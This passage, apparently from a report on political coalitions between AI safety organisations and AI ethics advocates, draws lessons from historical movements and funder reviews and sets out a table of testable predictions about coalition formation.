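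Beliefs about who should lead can also prevent coalitions. Many American women's organisations of the early 1970s avoided coalitions across racial lines because they thought people should campaign only on matters that affected them directly. Some ethics advocates hold a milder version of this view, that affected communities must lead. Safety organisations that want to work with these advocates may need to give those communities real decisions to make.

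Partners can change, though. American suffragists and temperance campaigners at first disagreed about the role of women, but they began to cooperate after the suffragists changed their rhetoric to stress women's special knowledge and its value in politics.

*Coalition Conditions for Success* (Public Welfare Foundation, 2025), a review for a criminal-justice funder, finds that single-issue "coalitions of convenience" suit quick mobilisation better than long-term coordination. According to a second review for the same funder (Public Welfare Foundation, 2025), coalition members offer better terms to people who share their beliefs. A safety organisation negotiating with Congress might therefore protect its closest allies before it protects civil-rights groups.

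The table turns these findings into predictions about AI coalitions.

| Influence | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Coalitions form fastest when one measure threatens both groups, and weaken when the threat passes | They form just as easily around new proposals, or grow after the threat has gone |
| Prior ties | Organisations that have worked together before join the next campaign together | Most partners are strangers |
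| Brokers | A few people or multi-issue organisations explain who joins | Coalitions without them form just as often |
| Resources | Money helps a coalition last, but poorer partners give up some of their aims | Poor coalitions last just as long, or poorer partners keep all their demands |
| Ideological distance | It matters little for one letter and much more for a long campaign | Distant partners run long campaigns as easily as close ones |
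| Trust | Partners with a history of keeping promises can resist a separate offer | Old partners split as readily as new ones |

The AI cases are only a rough test of these predictions. They are few and often involve the same organisations, so it is hard to separate the effect of prior ties from that of money or a good broker. Most of the older research also deals with protest movements, while AI coalitions have relied more on letters, lawsuits and lobbying.
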